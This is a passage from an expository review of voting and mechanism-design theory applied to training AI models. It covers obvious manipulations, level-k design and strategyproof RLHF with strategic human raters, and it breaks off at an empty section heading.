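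Borda also gives voters no obvious manipulation. When voters outnumber options, no single voter can rule out any option. With fewer voters, one of them sometimes can, but Aziz and Lam prove that she still has no obvious manipulation. Their proof covers every scoring rule in which each place earns more points than the place below it and the gap between neighbouring places never grows further down the ballot. This includes Borda because its gaps are all equal.

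Under t-approval, obvious manipulations appear when there are many options and few voters. Suppose three jurors each strike one of five draft answers, which is the same as approving four. Ties go to D first, then A, B, C and E. One juror ranks the drafts A, B, C, D, E. If she honestly strikes E, D wins unless another juror strikes it, so her worst case is D. If she strikes D instead, the other two jurors can remove at most two of A, B and C, and whichever is left beats E on the tie-break. Her worst case improves to C. With a fourth juror, the other three could strike A, B and C and leave E to win, so striking D would no longer improve her worst case.

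With n voters and m options, t-approval has an obvious manipulation exactly when n ≤ (m − 2)/(m − t), which means that at least two options always go unstruck and the tie-break always decides the winner. In simulations with three voters and 30 options, Aziz and Lam found that 65% of random rankings gave a voter an obvious manipulation when each voter struck one option, and 95% did when each struck four. An obvious manipulation is also computationally easy to find for every t, unlike a level-2 vote.

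A consultation in which a thousand people each strike one principle is at risk only if there are at least 1,002 principles. A small jury that approves or rejects many candidate answers is at much greater risk. The manipulations also depend on participants knowing the tie-breaking order in advance. If the three jurors broke ties at random, striking D would leave E with a chance of winning, and the juror's worst case would get worse.

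Arribillaga and Bonifacio (2022), in *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules*, studied a family of median rules for options that lie along a line. The designer adds n − 1 fixed ballots to the n voters' favourites, and the median of all these ballots wins. If preferences are single-peaked, every rule in the family is strategyproof. If they are not, a rule avoids obvious manipulations only if the lowest fixed ballot is at the bottom of the scale or one step above it, and the highest is at the top or one step below. The ordinary median of an odd number of three or more voters meets this condition, because it is equivalent to placing half of the fixed ballots at each end.

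A rule designed to favour the centre may fail the test. Suppose three jurors choose among policies numbered from 1 (always refuse) to 5 (always answer), and the designer places both fixed ballots at 3. Policy 3 then wins unless all three jurors favour policies on the same side of it. One juror likes 1 best and 2 least, because she thinks partial refusals are arbitrary. If she reports 1, policy 1, 2 or 3 could win. If she reports 3, policy 3 is certain to win, so she avoids her worst outcome, policy 2. Reporting 3 therefore meets the technical definition of an obvious manipulation, but it also removes any chance of policy 1, which can make it unattractive to a juror willing to take a risk.

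Arribillaga and Bonifacio also consider votes that select a set of items, as when participants decide which principles to include in a list. When a principle needs a fixed number of supporters to be included, the procedure has no obvious manipulation if that number is at least 2 and at most n − 1, where n is the number of participants. Otherwise one person could force a principle onto the list or keep it off.

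Most of these results depend on a single voter having little influence. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2026) extends the test to coalitions whose members know one another's preferences but not how outsiders will vote. A joint misreport is obvious if sincere reports could lead to an outcome that every member likes less than anything the misreport could produce. It is also obvious if the misreport could lead to an outcome that every member prefers to anything sincere reports could produce.

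Few rules satisfy this version. With three or more options, a rule that uses only voters' favourites is immune to coalitions of every size only if it is a dictatorship. Rules that always elect a majority's first choice, including all Condorcet rules, are also vulnerable when there are at least three voters and three options, except with exactly four voters and three options. Under these rules, a coalition of less than half the voters never has an obvious manipulation, because the remaining voters are a majority and could still elect any option. With an odd number of voters, some coalition with a bare majority always has an obvious manipulation. Such a coalition requires 501 coordinated people in a consultation of 1,001, but only three in a jury of five.

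Arribillaga and colleagues prove that Borda is immune to coalitions of every size in the exceptional case of four voters and three options. In larger electorates Borda can deny a majority its first choice, so their theorem about majority rules does not settle whether it is vulnerable, but an example shows that it can be. Suppose that three of five jurors rank the drafts A, B, C, and that ties go to A. If the three vote sincerely, the other two can elect B by submitting B, C, A, which gives B 7 points to A's 6. But the three can guarantee that A wins, without knowing anything about the other two, if two of them put C second. A then gets at least 6 points, B at most 5, and C at most 6, which is no better than a tie with A.

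Even for individuals, passing the test protects a rule only against participants who know nothing about how others will vote. Borda passes in the earlier five-juror election, although the B-supporters there needed only one step of reasoning and some knowledge of the other rankings to manipulate it. Plurality also passes, although Veselova and Karabekyan found that naive voters who know only a poll's winner can manipulate it. Laboratory elections can test whether people really overlook manipulations that are not obvious.

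### Strategically simple mechanisms

Börgers and Li (2018), in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, limit what participants have to think about rather than what they know. They assume that each participant may have a belief about what the others want and is certain that none of them will choose a weakly dominated report. A mechanism is the set of possible reports and the rule that turns them into an outcome. It is strategically simple if that belief and that certainty are always enough for a participant to identify a best report, without considering what the others believe.

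Strategyproof rules are trivially strategically simple, since participants can ignore each other. Börgers and Li characterise the larger class of strategically simple mechanisms when participants may have any beliefs about the others' preferences. They prove that a mechanism is strategically simple exactly when, for every combination of participants' rankings, one participant can settle the outcome alone, provided that everyone chooses among reports that are not weakly dominated for them. They call this participant a local dictator, who may be a different person for each combination.

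Plurality does not qualify in general. Suppose four people all rank A above B and B above C, and ties go to A, then B. Neither a vote for A nor a vote for B is weakly dominated for any of them, since a vote for B could stop C from winning. If each person chooses freely between those two votes, no one can settle the outcome alone.

In one procedure that qualifies, a chair picks two options and everyone else decides between them by majority vote. The others should vote sincerely, because majority voting between two options is strategyproof. The chair therefore has to estimate their preferences but not their beliefs.

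This makes everyone's task simple but gives the chair great power. Suppose the chair shortlists two of the three policies for the abortion question, and the 23 voters from the first section choose between them. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A chair who wants A therefore shortlists A and B, one who wants B shortlists B and C, and one who wants C shortlists C and A. Each chair gets the policy he wants, even though the voters report honestly.

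For two participants and three options, Börgers and Li found a strategically simple mechanism that treats both participants equally, which no strategyproof rule can do in that setting. Option A is the default and wins if either participant votes for it. Otherwise, each participant votes for B or C and marks the vote as strong or weak. If both choose the same option, it wins. If they disagree, a strong vote beats a weak one, two weak votes elect B, and two strong votes elect A.

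This mechanism can still reward exaggeration. For example, one person might rank C, B, A and value them at 1, u and 0. If the other person votes for B, her weak vote for C elects B, which is worth u to her. Her strong vote elects C if the other person's vote is weak, but A if it is strong. The other person's best vote for B is weak if they rank A last and strong if they rank C last. If p is the probability that a B-supporter ranks A last, her strong vote has an expected value of p, so she exaggerates whenever p is greater than u, and the only belief she needs is about the other person's ranking.

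If she exaggerates and the other person votes strongly for B, A wins although both prefer B. Börgers and Li consider this loss small because they expect her to take the risk only when B is worth little more to her than A. But with p = 0.5, she would take it even if B were worth 0.4. In their numerical comparison, however, the mechanism produces higher expected welfare than letting one of the two people decide, if all preferences and beliefs are equally likely.

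"Strategically Simple Mechanisms" does not fully describe strategically simple voting mechanisms for more than two people or more than three options. It also raises the objection that people in experiments often fail to notice when they have a strategy that is best whatever the others do, so there is little reason to expect them to manage the reasoning that strategic simplicity requires. The paper's answer is that organisers can explain this reasoning briefly and persuasively, even if participants would not find it unaided.

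### Designing for level-k participants

In level-k mechanism design, the designer has an intended outcome for each combination of private preferences and wants to obtain it from people who reason at levels 1, 2 and perhaps higher. The usual benchmark for participants who reason without limit is Bayesian incentive compatibility, which requires that each person does best on average by being sincere if everyone else is sincere, given their beliefs about the others' preferences.

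This requirement is weaker than strategyproofness. For example, Borda with ties broken at random satisfies it for a voter who thinks all rankings by the others are equally likely. She expects no option to start with an advantage, so she should give more points to the options she likes more. Borda may not satisfy it for a voter who knows which option is her favourite's closest rival.

Designers could plausibly do better than this benchmark when people's beliefs about each other are too simple. Suppose, for example, that Ann wants an assistant to answer medical questions freely, Ben wants it to refuse them, and the compromise is to answer with warnings. Each values their own favourite at 1 and the other's at 0. Each is equally likely to be mild or intense, and the compromise is worth 0.8 to a mild person and 0.2 to an intense one. The developer wants the compromise if both are mild, the intense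 person's favourite if only one is intense, and a coin toss if both are.

If the developer asks two people how strongly they feel, a mild person gains by claiming to be intense. So the developer adds a third answer, "unsure". If only one person answers "unsure", the other gets their favourite if they answered "mild" and their least favourite if they answered "intense". If both answer "unsure", the developer drops the feature, which is worth 0 to both. The table shows what each answer is worth on average to a mild person.

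| What a mild person expects of the other | "Mild" | "Intense" | "Unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random answer | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| An honest answer | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

If level-0 participants answer at random, both mild and intense people at level 1 tell the truth, and the developer gets the intended outcome every time. But a mild person at level 2 expects the others to answer honestly, as level-1 participants do, and so claims to be intense. If level-0 participants answer honestly instead of at random, the scheme already fails at level 1.

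De Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2016) prove in *Level-k Mechanism Design* that designers cannot avoid the usual incentive constraint if they have one intended outcome for each combination of preferences and want it at every level. They require the procedure to work for every mixture of levels from 1 up to some maximum of at least 2. A level-2 participant, who expects level-1 opponents, therefore expects the intended outcome. If she instead submitted the report she would have made with different preferences, she would get the outcome intended for those preferences. The procedure works only if she does not want to do this, which is a slightly stricter form of the usual incentive constraint. The constraint applies even if the designer can choose the anchor.

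They also show that this stricter constraint is sufficient when the anchor is honesty. If sincerity is the best reply to sincere opponents, participants are sincere at level 1, and therefore at level 2 and every level above. With a random anchor, the constraint is sufficient in some settings, but others need a further condition. Shallow reasoning does make it easier to protect a procedure against small mistakes in the designer's model. De Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2023), in *Continuous level-k mechanism design*, find that this robustness requires almost nothing extra when participants are at low levels, whereas it is very demanding when they play an equilibrium.

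A designer can avoid the usual constraints if everyone reasons at the same known depth, or if the outcome may vary with depth. De Clippel and colleagues discuss an "exotic auction" by Crawford and co-authors that can raise as much revenue as the seller likes when both bidders' levels of reasoning are odd, and nothing otherwise. De Clippel and colleagues advise caution about such designs. A person's depth of reasoning does not determine what they want, so there is little reason to let it decide the outcome, and a designer who misjudges the mix of levels could lose a great deal.

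Kneeland (2017), in *Mechanism design with level-k types*, finds that a designer can achieve more when several outcomes are acceptable. In her example, a seller's cost is 2 or 6, a buyer's value is 3 or 7, and all combinations are equally likely. The designer wants a sale whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost, but does not care about the price. When the value is 7 and the cost is 2, the price must be at most 4 to stop the buyer from claiming a value of 3, and at least 5 to stop the seller from claiming a cost of 6. No price satisfies both conditions, so efficient trade is impossible in equilibrium.

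Kneeland proves that it becomes possible with level-k traders if level-0 traders act at random. The designer can make the price depend on the traders' levels as well as their values and costs, and a single procedure works whatever a trader believes about the mix of lower levels.

In *Efficient mechanisms for level-k bilateral trading*, Crawford reaches a less positive result because he mostly considers procedures in which traders report only a value or a cost. Under that restriction, as Kneeland explains, level-k reasoning allows efficient trade only where equilibrium reasoning already does. If the designer also doesn't know the traders' levels and wants them all to report honestly, de Clippel and colleagues note that the only option is a price set at random in advance. Traders can then only accept or refuse the price, so the procedure is strategyproof.

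Crawford says that the revelation principle, which lets designers consider only procedures that ask directly for people's preferences, fails in level-k models. De Clippel and colleagues prove a level-k version of the principle, but the two claims are compatible. Ann and Ben's "unsure" button shows why direct questions can be too restrictive. Nobody at level 1 or 2 presses it, but its presence changes what level-1 participants do. De Clippel and colleagues prove only that such devices cannot produce a single intended outcome at all levels unless that outcome satisfies the usual constraints.

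Rubbini (2023), in *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations*, explains why the results for single outcomes and sets of outcomes differ so much. If only one outcome can result, everyone expects the same one, so it has to give all participants a reason to be honest at once. If several can result, different people may expect different ones, and the designer can give each person a separate reason to be honest. He also finds that the usual constraints still apply to single outcomes under a wide class of theories of behaviour, including level-k. The exceptions are theories in which people may fail to notice that they could gain by imitating someone with different preferences.

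For votes on AI behaviour, the choice of level-0 anchor probably matters more than these differences. The results that relax the constraints mostly assume that level-0 participants choose at random, but voting theorists have good reasons to assume that unreflective voters are sincere. If they are, and the procedure asks people what they want, level-1 participants have no false belief for the design to exploit. Any rule under which someone could gain by misreporting when everyone else is honest gives a level-1 participant the same incentive.

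### When participants reason further or take advice

The guarantees fail under different conditions, so a designer who relies on one needs to know which assumption is most likely to be false.

| Guarantee | What it assumes about participants | If some reason more deeply | If an adviser tells them the best misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obvious manipulations | They know the rule but nothing about the other reports | Can fail if they can predict the other reports | Fails whenever the other reports allow a profitable misreport |
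| Strategic simplicity | They have beliefs about others' preferences and are certain that nobody uses a dominated report | Holds | Holds, but a local dictator gains from better information |
| Level-k design for all levels | They share the beliefs about preferences that the designer assumes | Holds | Can fail if the adviser knows the actual reports |
| Level-k design for one level | They all reason at the depth, and from the anchor, that the designer assumes | Can fail | Can fail |

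Advice threatens a rule without obvious manipulations more than deeper reasoning does, because one well-informed campaigner can find a manipulation and tell everyone else how to use it. If both camps in the earlier Borda election followed advice to bury each other's favourite, the winner would be C, the option that most jurors like least.

Advice matters less in the procedure with a chair and a shortlist. Voters gain nothing from it, since honesty is already their best choice. But the chair could learn from an accurate poll of the voters which shortlist leads to the policy he wants.

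## Theory of trained models: averages, medians and strategic raters

Suppose a developer asks five people how cautious an assistant should be about medical questions, on a scale from 0 to 10, and uses the average of their answers. Their ideals are 4, 5, 5, 6 and 10, and each person wants the result to be as close as possible to their ideal. If everyone answers honestly, the result is 6.

A person with ideal t who expects the other four reports to total S can bring the average to exactly t by entering 5t − S. If that number falls outside the scale, their best option is the nearest end of the scale. At level 1, everyone expects the others to report sincerely. The person with ideal 4 expects the others to total 26 and would need to enter 20 − 26 = −6, so she enters 0. The two people with ideal 5 each expect the others to total 25, so they enter 25 − 25 = 0. The person with ideal 6 expects sincere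 reports to average 6, so she enters 6. The person with ideal 10 would need to enter 30, so he stays at 10.

| Everyone reasons at | Ideal 4 | Ideal 5 | Ideal 5 | Ideal 6 | Ideal 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Level 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Level 2 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 8.4 |
| Level 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Level 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

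The level-1 result of 3.2 is lower than anyone wanted, because three people pull the average down and each expects to be the only one doing so. At level 2, everyone allows for this pull and overcorrects. A person with ideal 5 now expects the others to total 16, so they enter 25 − 16 = 9 to bring the average to 5. The result rises to 8.4, above four of the five ideals. Further reasoning does not help, since the result alternates between 2 and 10 from level 3 onwards.

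In the Nash equilibrium, the average is 5. The person with ideal 4 enters 0, the people with ideals 6 and 10 both enter 10, and the two with ideal 5 enter numbers that add up to 5, such as 2.5 each. The total is 25, and nobody can do better by changing only their own number. The equilibrium average equals the median ideal here, but this isn't always so. With ideals of 0, 0, 9, 9 and 9, the equilibrium reports are 0, 0, 10, 10 and 10, so the average is 6 although the median ideal is 9.

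The table exaggerates how unstable averaging is. It assumes that all five people reason at the same level and that each is certain the others are exactly one level below, so they mostly err in the same direction. If only the two people with ideal 5 reason at level 1 and the rest are sincere, the reports are 4, 0, 0, 6 and 10, and the result is 4. These two overshoot and end up as far from their ideal as they would have been if everyone had reported sincerely.

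Uncertainty about the others' levels also makes the swings smaller. Suppose each person thinks every other person is equally likely to be at level 0 or level 1, as someone at level 2 of a cognitive hierarchy might, and tries to bring the expected average to their own ideal. They then enter 0, 4.5, 4.5, 10 and 10, which average 5.8. This is close to the sincere average, although only the person with ideal 10 entered their true ideal.

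### The median and people with nothing to gain

If the developer takes the median, the result is 5 when everyone reports sincerely, and no one can gain by misreporting, whatever they expect of the others. Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that when preferences are single-peaked along a line, every rule with this property (strategyproofness) that treats people alike and uses only their favourite points is a median of those points and some fixed ballots chosen by the designer.

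However, an insincere report can still be reasonable under a strategyproof rule. A level-1 person with ideal 5 expects a median of 5 whether she enters 5 or 0. If both people with ideal 5 enter 0, the reports are 0, 0, 4, 6 and 10, and the median falls to 4, which both like less than 5. Elkind and colleagues avoid this problem in their voting model by assuming that people who cannot gain from a misreport stay sincere. The median rule needs the same assumption to ensure the sincere result at level 1.

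### From one number to a reward model

A reward model has to infer many numbers from raters' comparisons of answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects these comparisons but is missing from the training data, such as a rater's identity or aims. The Borda equivalence implies that raters have an incentive to misreport, and hidden context makes misreports hard to detect, because a rater who buries a rival answer can leave the same data as one who sincerely dislikes it. As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range can alert the developer to disagreement, but it doesn't show whether the disagreement is sincere.

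In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study developers who do keep track of which rater made each comparison. Each of N raters compares n pairs of answers that the developer chose in advance. Every answer has known features, such as how direct it is and how many warnings it gives, and each rater values an answer by a weighted sum of these features. A sincere rater chooses between two answers with the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry formula gives for her weights. A strategic rater chooses as if she had different weights, because she cares about what the finished assistant does. The developer wants the assistant to give raters the highest average value.

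The paper proves that raters can manipulate two existing methods designed for diverse preferences. One of them, Pessimistic Social Welfare, estimates how much each rater values each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. The paper's example has two raters and two answers. Suppose the first rater cares only about directness and the second only about warnings, each with a weight of 1.

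| | Directness | Warnings | Value to rater 1 | Value to rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Answer B | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 |

With sincere reports, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 3/4. But the first rater can pretend to dislike warnings as much as she likes directness. Her reported value for A then falls to 0, A's total falls to 1/2, and B wins.

The other method, MaxMin-RLHF, is designed to protect the worst-off rater. The same lie works there if the second rater values both features equally, because the first rater appears to get nothing from A.

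In both cases the first rater needs only one step of reasoning, since she expects the second to be sincere. A second step can undo the manipulation of Pessimistic Social Welfare. At level 1 the second rater stays sincere because he is content with A. At level 2 he expects the first rater to lie and can double his reported weight on warnings, so that A wins again by a total of 1 to 3/4. The winner is A at level 0, B at level 1 and A at level 2, as in the five-juror Borda election.

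### A feature that nobody cares about

One strategic rater can do far more damage by exaggerating the weight of an irrelevant feature. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this with a general construction. For example, suppose there are eleven raters, and no rater's reported weights can exceed 10 in overall size. Ten raters care only about accuracy, and the eleventh cares only about whether the assistant uses a certain political term, each with a weight of 1. Answer A scores 0.9999 for accuracy and 0 for everything else. Answer B scores 0 for accuracy, 0.01 for the political term and 0.99995 for bullet points, which no rater cares about.

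If everyone is sincere, A wins with a total value of 9.999 to B's 0.01. The eleventh rater cannot change this by exaggerating his real interest, because even a weight of 10 on the political term would give B only 0.1. But if he reports a weight of 10 on bullet points, B's reported total rises to 9.9995 and B narrowly beats A. He gains 0.01, and the other ten raters lose nearly all the value they would have got from A. The damage can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible outcome as the eleventh rater's real stake shrinks.

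But this example is fragile. It works because each of the ten honest raters uses only a tenth of the strength the method allows. If one of them doubled her weight on accuracy, A would win easily. The eleventh rater also has to know which features the answers have, which of those features the others ignore, and roughly how strongly the others feel. A rater who sees only pairs of answers would struggle to learn all this.

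### The cost of making training strategyproof

A developer might respond by requiring a strategyproof method. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further restrictions, any such method will in the worst case produce an assistant that gives raters at most 1/N of the value the best assistant would give them, however many comparisons they make.

The proof turns elections into training problems. Each option in the election becomes an answer with its own feature, and each rater's weights reproduce one voter's ranking. The weights are close to 1 for the voter's first and second choices and close to 0 for everything else. A strategyproof training method would then be a strategyproof voting rule. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that such a rule must either follow one fixed rater's preferences or choose between two fixed answers.

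Both possibilities can lose most of the value available to the raters. Suppose the method always obeys the first of N raters, who likes A best and B almost as much, while everyone else likes B best and A least. The method picks A, which is worth about 1 in total, although B is worth about N. If the method can choose only between two fixed answers, all the raters may like those two least, and the total value is then close to 0.

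Choosing at random does not avoid the problem. Suppose 100 raters each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them, and share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. The shared second choice has a total value of 99, but following a randomly chosen rater gives only about 1. The remaining random rules can only choose between fixed pairs of answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues rule these out by adding so many possible compromise answers that such a rule will rarely pick the right one.

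These are worst cases. If raters largely agree, a strategyproof method may lose little, so a developer cannot predict the loss for a real group from the bound alone.

### The pessimistic median

To get a better result, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problems that the method has to solve. For each rater, their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, finds the feature weights that make that rater's comparisons most likely (the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE) and draws a region of uncertainty around them. For every combination of weights within these regions, it takes the median weight for each feature across raters. It then scores each assistant using the medians least favourable to it, and chooses the assistant with the highest score.

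Their key assumption is that the developer can vary the assistant's average level of each feature independently of the others. If so, the achievable combinations of averages form a box, and the best assistant maximizes every feature with a positive median weight and minimizes every feature with a negative one. With perfect data and an odd number of raters, this amounts to a majority vote on each feature. A rater who wants more warnings can only hurt herself by claiming to want fewer, and exaggerating how much she wants them does not give her vote more weight.

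Real features are often linked. An assistant that adds more warnings usually becomes less concise, for example. Suppose the developer can offer only answers A and B from the earlier table, and three raters have these weights:

| | Directness | Warnings | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 10 | 4 | B (7.5 to 7) |
| Rater 2 | 8 | 8 | A (8 to 6) |
| Rater 3 | 20 | 6 | B (15 to 13) |
| Median | 10 | 6 | A (8 to 7.5) |

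The median weights select A. If the first rater doubles her reported weight on directness to 20, the median for directness becomes 20, and B wins by 15 to 13. She gains by exaggerating because, in this example, more directness means fewer warnings. If the developer could offer maximum directness and maximum warnings, all three raters would want that, and she would have no reason to exaggerate.

Even with the box assumption, the algorithm is only approximately strategyproof. Errors in estimating the weights can flip the sign of a median, which lets raters gain slightly by misreporting. With high probability, this gain is at most a constant times κ√(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. The factor κ is large when a rater's comparisons reveal little about some of the assistants that the developer could build. A rater cannot influence κ, because it depends on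 which answers she sees, not on which she prefers. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound.

If all raters are sincere, the loss in average value is at most about √(d/N) plus N√(d/n), again up to constants and a coverage factor. Adding raters shrinks the first term but enlarges the second, so for the bound to approach zero, the number of comparisons per rater must grow faster than the square of the number of raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the assistant approaches the best possible one as raters and comparisons increase.

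Their argument also holds only if the population's median weight matches its average weight. Suppose 60% of people give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it a weight of −5. The average is −1.4, so the best assistant would minimise the feature, but the median stays at 1 however many raters join. The algorithm then overrides a minority with strong preferences, like the poorer students in the Pell Grant example.

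### Voting on each question

Wojtowicz and colleagues treat each question that users will ask as a separate issue, so they do not need features to vary independently. They also value answers by weighted features, but their assistant chooses between only two answers to each question. They describe an assistant by its impact, a list of how much its choices raise or lower each feature on average compared with tossing a coin. Always giving answer B from the earlier table, instead of tossing a coin between A and B, raises directness by 1/8 and lowers warnings by 1/4. A rater's benefit is the sum of these changes, each multiplied by her weight for that feature.

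The possible impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, which the paper calls impact space. Total benefit is a weighted sum over this space, so a developer can find the best impact by standard linear optimisation and then work back to a model that produces it, or comes as close as the developer likes. This also means that a procedure is strategyproof exactly when it in effect offers each participant a menu of impacts that depends only on other people's reports, and picks her favourite from it.

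Voting by issues meets this test. For each question, the developer counts how many participants prefer each of the two answers. The chance that the assistant gives an answer must never fall when that answer gains a supporter, and it must be 100% when everyone prefers that answer. Each participant's total benefit is the sum of her benefits from each question, and her vote on one question does not affect the others, so she does best by voting sincerely on all of them.

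Majority voting on each question is one such rule. Another is equivalent to a random dictatorship, in which the developer picks one participant at random and follows that person's preferences. If 60% of participants prefer an answer, the assistant gives it 60% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the developer doesn't need to hold the lottery, because a single model with ordinary randomness in its choices can give every participant the same expected benefit as the lottery would, exactly or to any desired accuracy.

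The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply because each question is restricted to two answers. An assistant that writes text can choose among countless answers, and votes on pairs of them may not produce a winner, as the circular majorities in the 23-ballot example show. The results also hold only if participants care about each question separately and the developer knows, at least approximately, which questions users will ask.

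Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can still lose arbitrarily close to all of the benefit that the best assistant would provide. The worst cases arise when a few people feel strongly about something and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite.

### Why intensity matters

Ordinary RLHF can behave like a random dictatorship when raters answer without noise, because their data then show only which answer each of them prefers. A rater can misreport only by choosing the answer she likes less, which makes the assistant more likely to give it. This is why reward learning is strategyproof in the noise-free case that Wojtowicz and colleagues describe.

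The result changes if raters sometimes choose the answer they like less, as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes. How often a rater chooses an answer then also indicates how strongly she prefers it. A rater who values one answer a single point above another should choose it about 73% of the time. If she acts as though the gap were two points, she chooses it about 88% of the time, and the assistant becomes more likely to give it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that exaggerating in this way benefits the rater whatever the other raters do, and that exaggerating more always benefits her more.

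But a rater can exaggerate only up to the point of choosing the preferred answer every time. In a pool of 100 raters who each supply an equal share of the labels, one rater moving from 73% to 100% would raise the assistant's chance of giving that answer by only about 0.27 percentage points. If every rater does this, the result is the same as in the noise-free case, a random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that the difference between the noisy and noise-free results shrinks quickly as raters become more decisive.

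In these models, a sincere rater is expected to choose against her preference some of the time, so a rater who always marks the answer she prefers is misreporting, even though many people would call her honest. Kleine Buening and colleagues deliberately define misreporting in terms of weights rather than individual choices to separate strategic behaviour from the correction of random mistakes, but a real rater may see no difference between the two.

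The two papers disagree less than their main results suggest. Pessimistic Social Welfare adds up the raters' estimated weights and selects only the answer with the highest total, so a rater who exaggerates can outweigh several others and change the winner. By contrast, in the pooled model that Wojtowicz and colleagues study, a rater's influence on a question cannot exceed her share of the labels.

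With noise-free labels and equal shares, the first rater gains nothing by lying about warnings. She chooses B and the second rater chooses A, so the assistant gives each answer half the time. Pretending to dislike warnings changes nothing, since she was already choosing B. The drawback is that the second rater cannot show that he has more to lose from B than she has from A.

### How much is lost on real preferences

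Wojtowicz and colleagues use four sets of human choices to estimate how much participants lose under a random dictatorship. They measure the loss as the share of the best possible gain over coin tossing that participants miss. In the kidney data, people choose which of two patients should receive a transplant. The food rescue data come from 19 stakeholders of a charity that distributes donated food. The Moral Machine data contain choices about whom a vehicle should spare in an unavoidable accident, and Community Alignment contains comparisons of language model answers by people in five countries.

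| Data | Loss under random dictatorship | Average majority margin | Choices the fitted weights predict correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Community Alignment | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| Food rescue | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

A margin of 0.60 corresponds to an 80–20 split. The more people agree, the smaller the loss from following a randomly chosen person. These losses are much smaller than the worst cases in either paper, partly because people in the kidney and food rescue data mostly agree on which features are good and differ only in how much they care about them.

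The Moral Machine figure is the least certain, because the fitted weights predict held-out choices only slightly better than guessing. All four figures also assume that the recorded choices were sincere, so they measure the loss from using the strategyproof rule but not how much manipulation it would prevent.

Some of this loss may be avoidable. The comparison does not include majority voting on each question, which is also strategyproof in this framework and would lose nothing if everyone felt equally strongly about every question.

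Wojtowicz and colleagues also test harm-bounded procedures, which maximise total benefit while keeping every participant above a chosen floor. In the Community Alignment data, a random dictatorship, ordinary RLHF and the assistant with the highest total benefit all leave some people worse off than a coin toss would. A floor prevents this by giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. The developer has to use participants' reports to identify who needs protection, so participants may have a reason to overstate their losses, as they do under MaxMin-RLHF.

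The same data suggest that the pessimistic median's guarantees are far from useful at realistic scales. In Community Alignment, 2,387 people made about 57 comparisons each, and the researchers described the answers by 15 features, so N√(d/n) is more than 1,200. Even for the kidney data, with 77 people, about 480 comparisons each and five features, it is about 8. If an assistant's value can only lie between −1 and 1, the loss cannot exceed 2, so the bound rules nothing out in either case. The algorithm may perform much better than its bound, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

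### Paying and weighting raters

A developer can use payments to make sincere reporting optimal for participants without giving up the best result. Haoran Sun and colleagues proposed a payment scheme in 2024 for fine-tuning a model on several participants' reward functions. Kleine Buening and colleagues group it with schemes that often extend the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which each participant pays for the loss their report causes the others.

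In the example with two raters, the first rater's lie about warnings moves the result from A to B. This raises her value from 1/2 to 3/4 but lowers the second rater's by 1/2. She would have to pay that 1/2, so lying would leave her with 1/4, while sincerity gives her 1/2 with no payment. However, the second rater has to pay 1/4 even when both are sincere, because his report moves the result from B to A. A public body could hardly charge citizens for changing the outcome of a consultation, and Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

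Developers more commonly pay raters for careful work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a rater who either considers a comparison properly or chooses at random to save effort. It proposes paying bonuses based on how consistent raters are with themselves. If payments rise in proportion to measured quality, the gap between the contract and the ideal one shrinks at a rate of 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons checked. The paper proves that no other type of contract can close the gap faster.

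These bonuses do not discourage strategic misreporting, because a rater who falsely rates the same kind of answer low every time is self-consistent. In the kidney data, people who saw the same comparison again changed their answer 6.9% of the time. A rater who exaggerates would change answers less often and could earn a larger bonus than an honest rater who wavers.

Other schemes reward raters for agreeing with each other. Honesty is then usually a best reply to honest raters, so if level-0 raters are honest, it is usually a best reply at every higher level too. But if level-0 raters answer at random, a level-1 rater gains nothing from answering carefully, because she expects others' answers to match hers only by luck. On contested questions, these schemes may also penalise people for sincerely holding a minority view.

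Developers can also adjust how much each rater counts. In 2024, Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan proposed an online scheme that collects feedback over many rounds and shifts weight towards the most accurate raters. Raters who misreport lose influence later, which deters only those who think about later rounds. Kleine Buening and colleagues add that the scheme assumes raters want to influence the estimated preferences rather than the assistant's final behaviour. The scheme also needs some standard of accuracy, which is hard to find when people disagree about values.

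*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a related method for comparisons by ordinary, unvetted users. It uses gaps in performance between models to estimate each user's quality, then filters and weights the data by that estimate. This could reduce the influence of people who sincerely prefer the weaker model's style. The guarantee for random dictatorships also does not cover weights that depend on reports. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that sincerity is optimal even for participants who do not know their weights, but only if their own reports cannot change those weights.

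Finally, a developer can train the aggregation rule itself to resist manipulation. An and Du review this approach, which researchers have developed mostly for auctions. Training penalizes a neural network for regret, the most that a participant could gain by misreporting. Measuring regret requires searching for the best misreport. If the search is too weak, the network can appear to reward honesty even though a stronger search would find a profitable misreport.

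### Raters who reason one or two steps ahead

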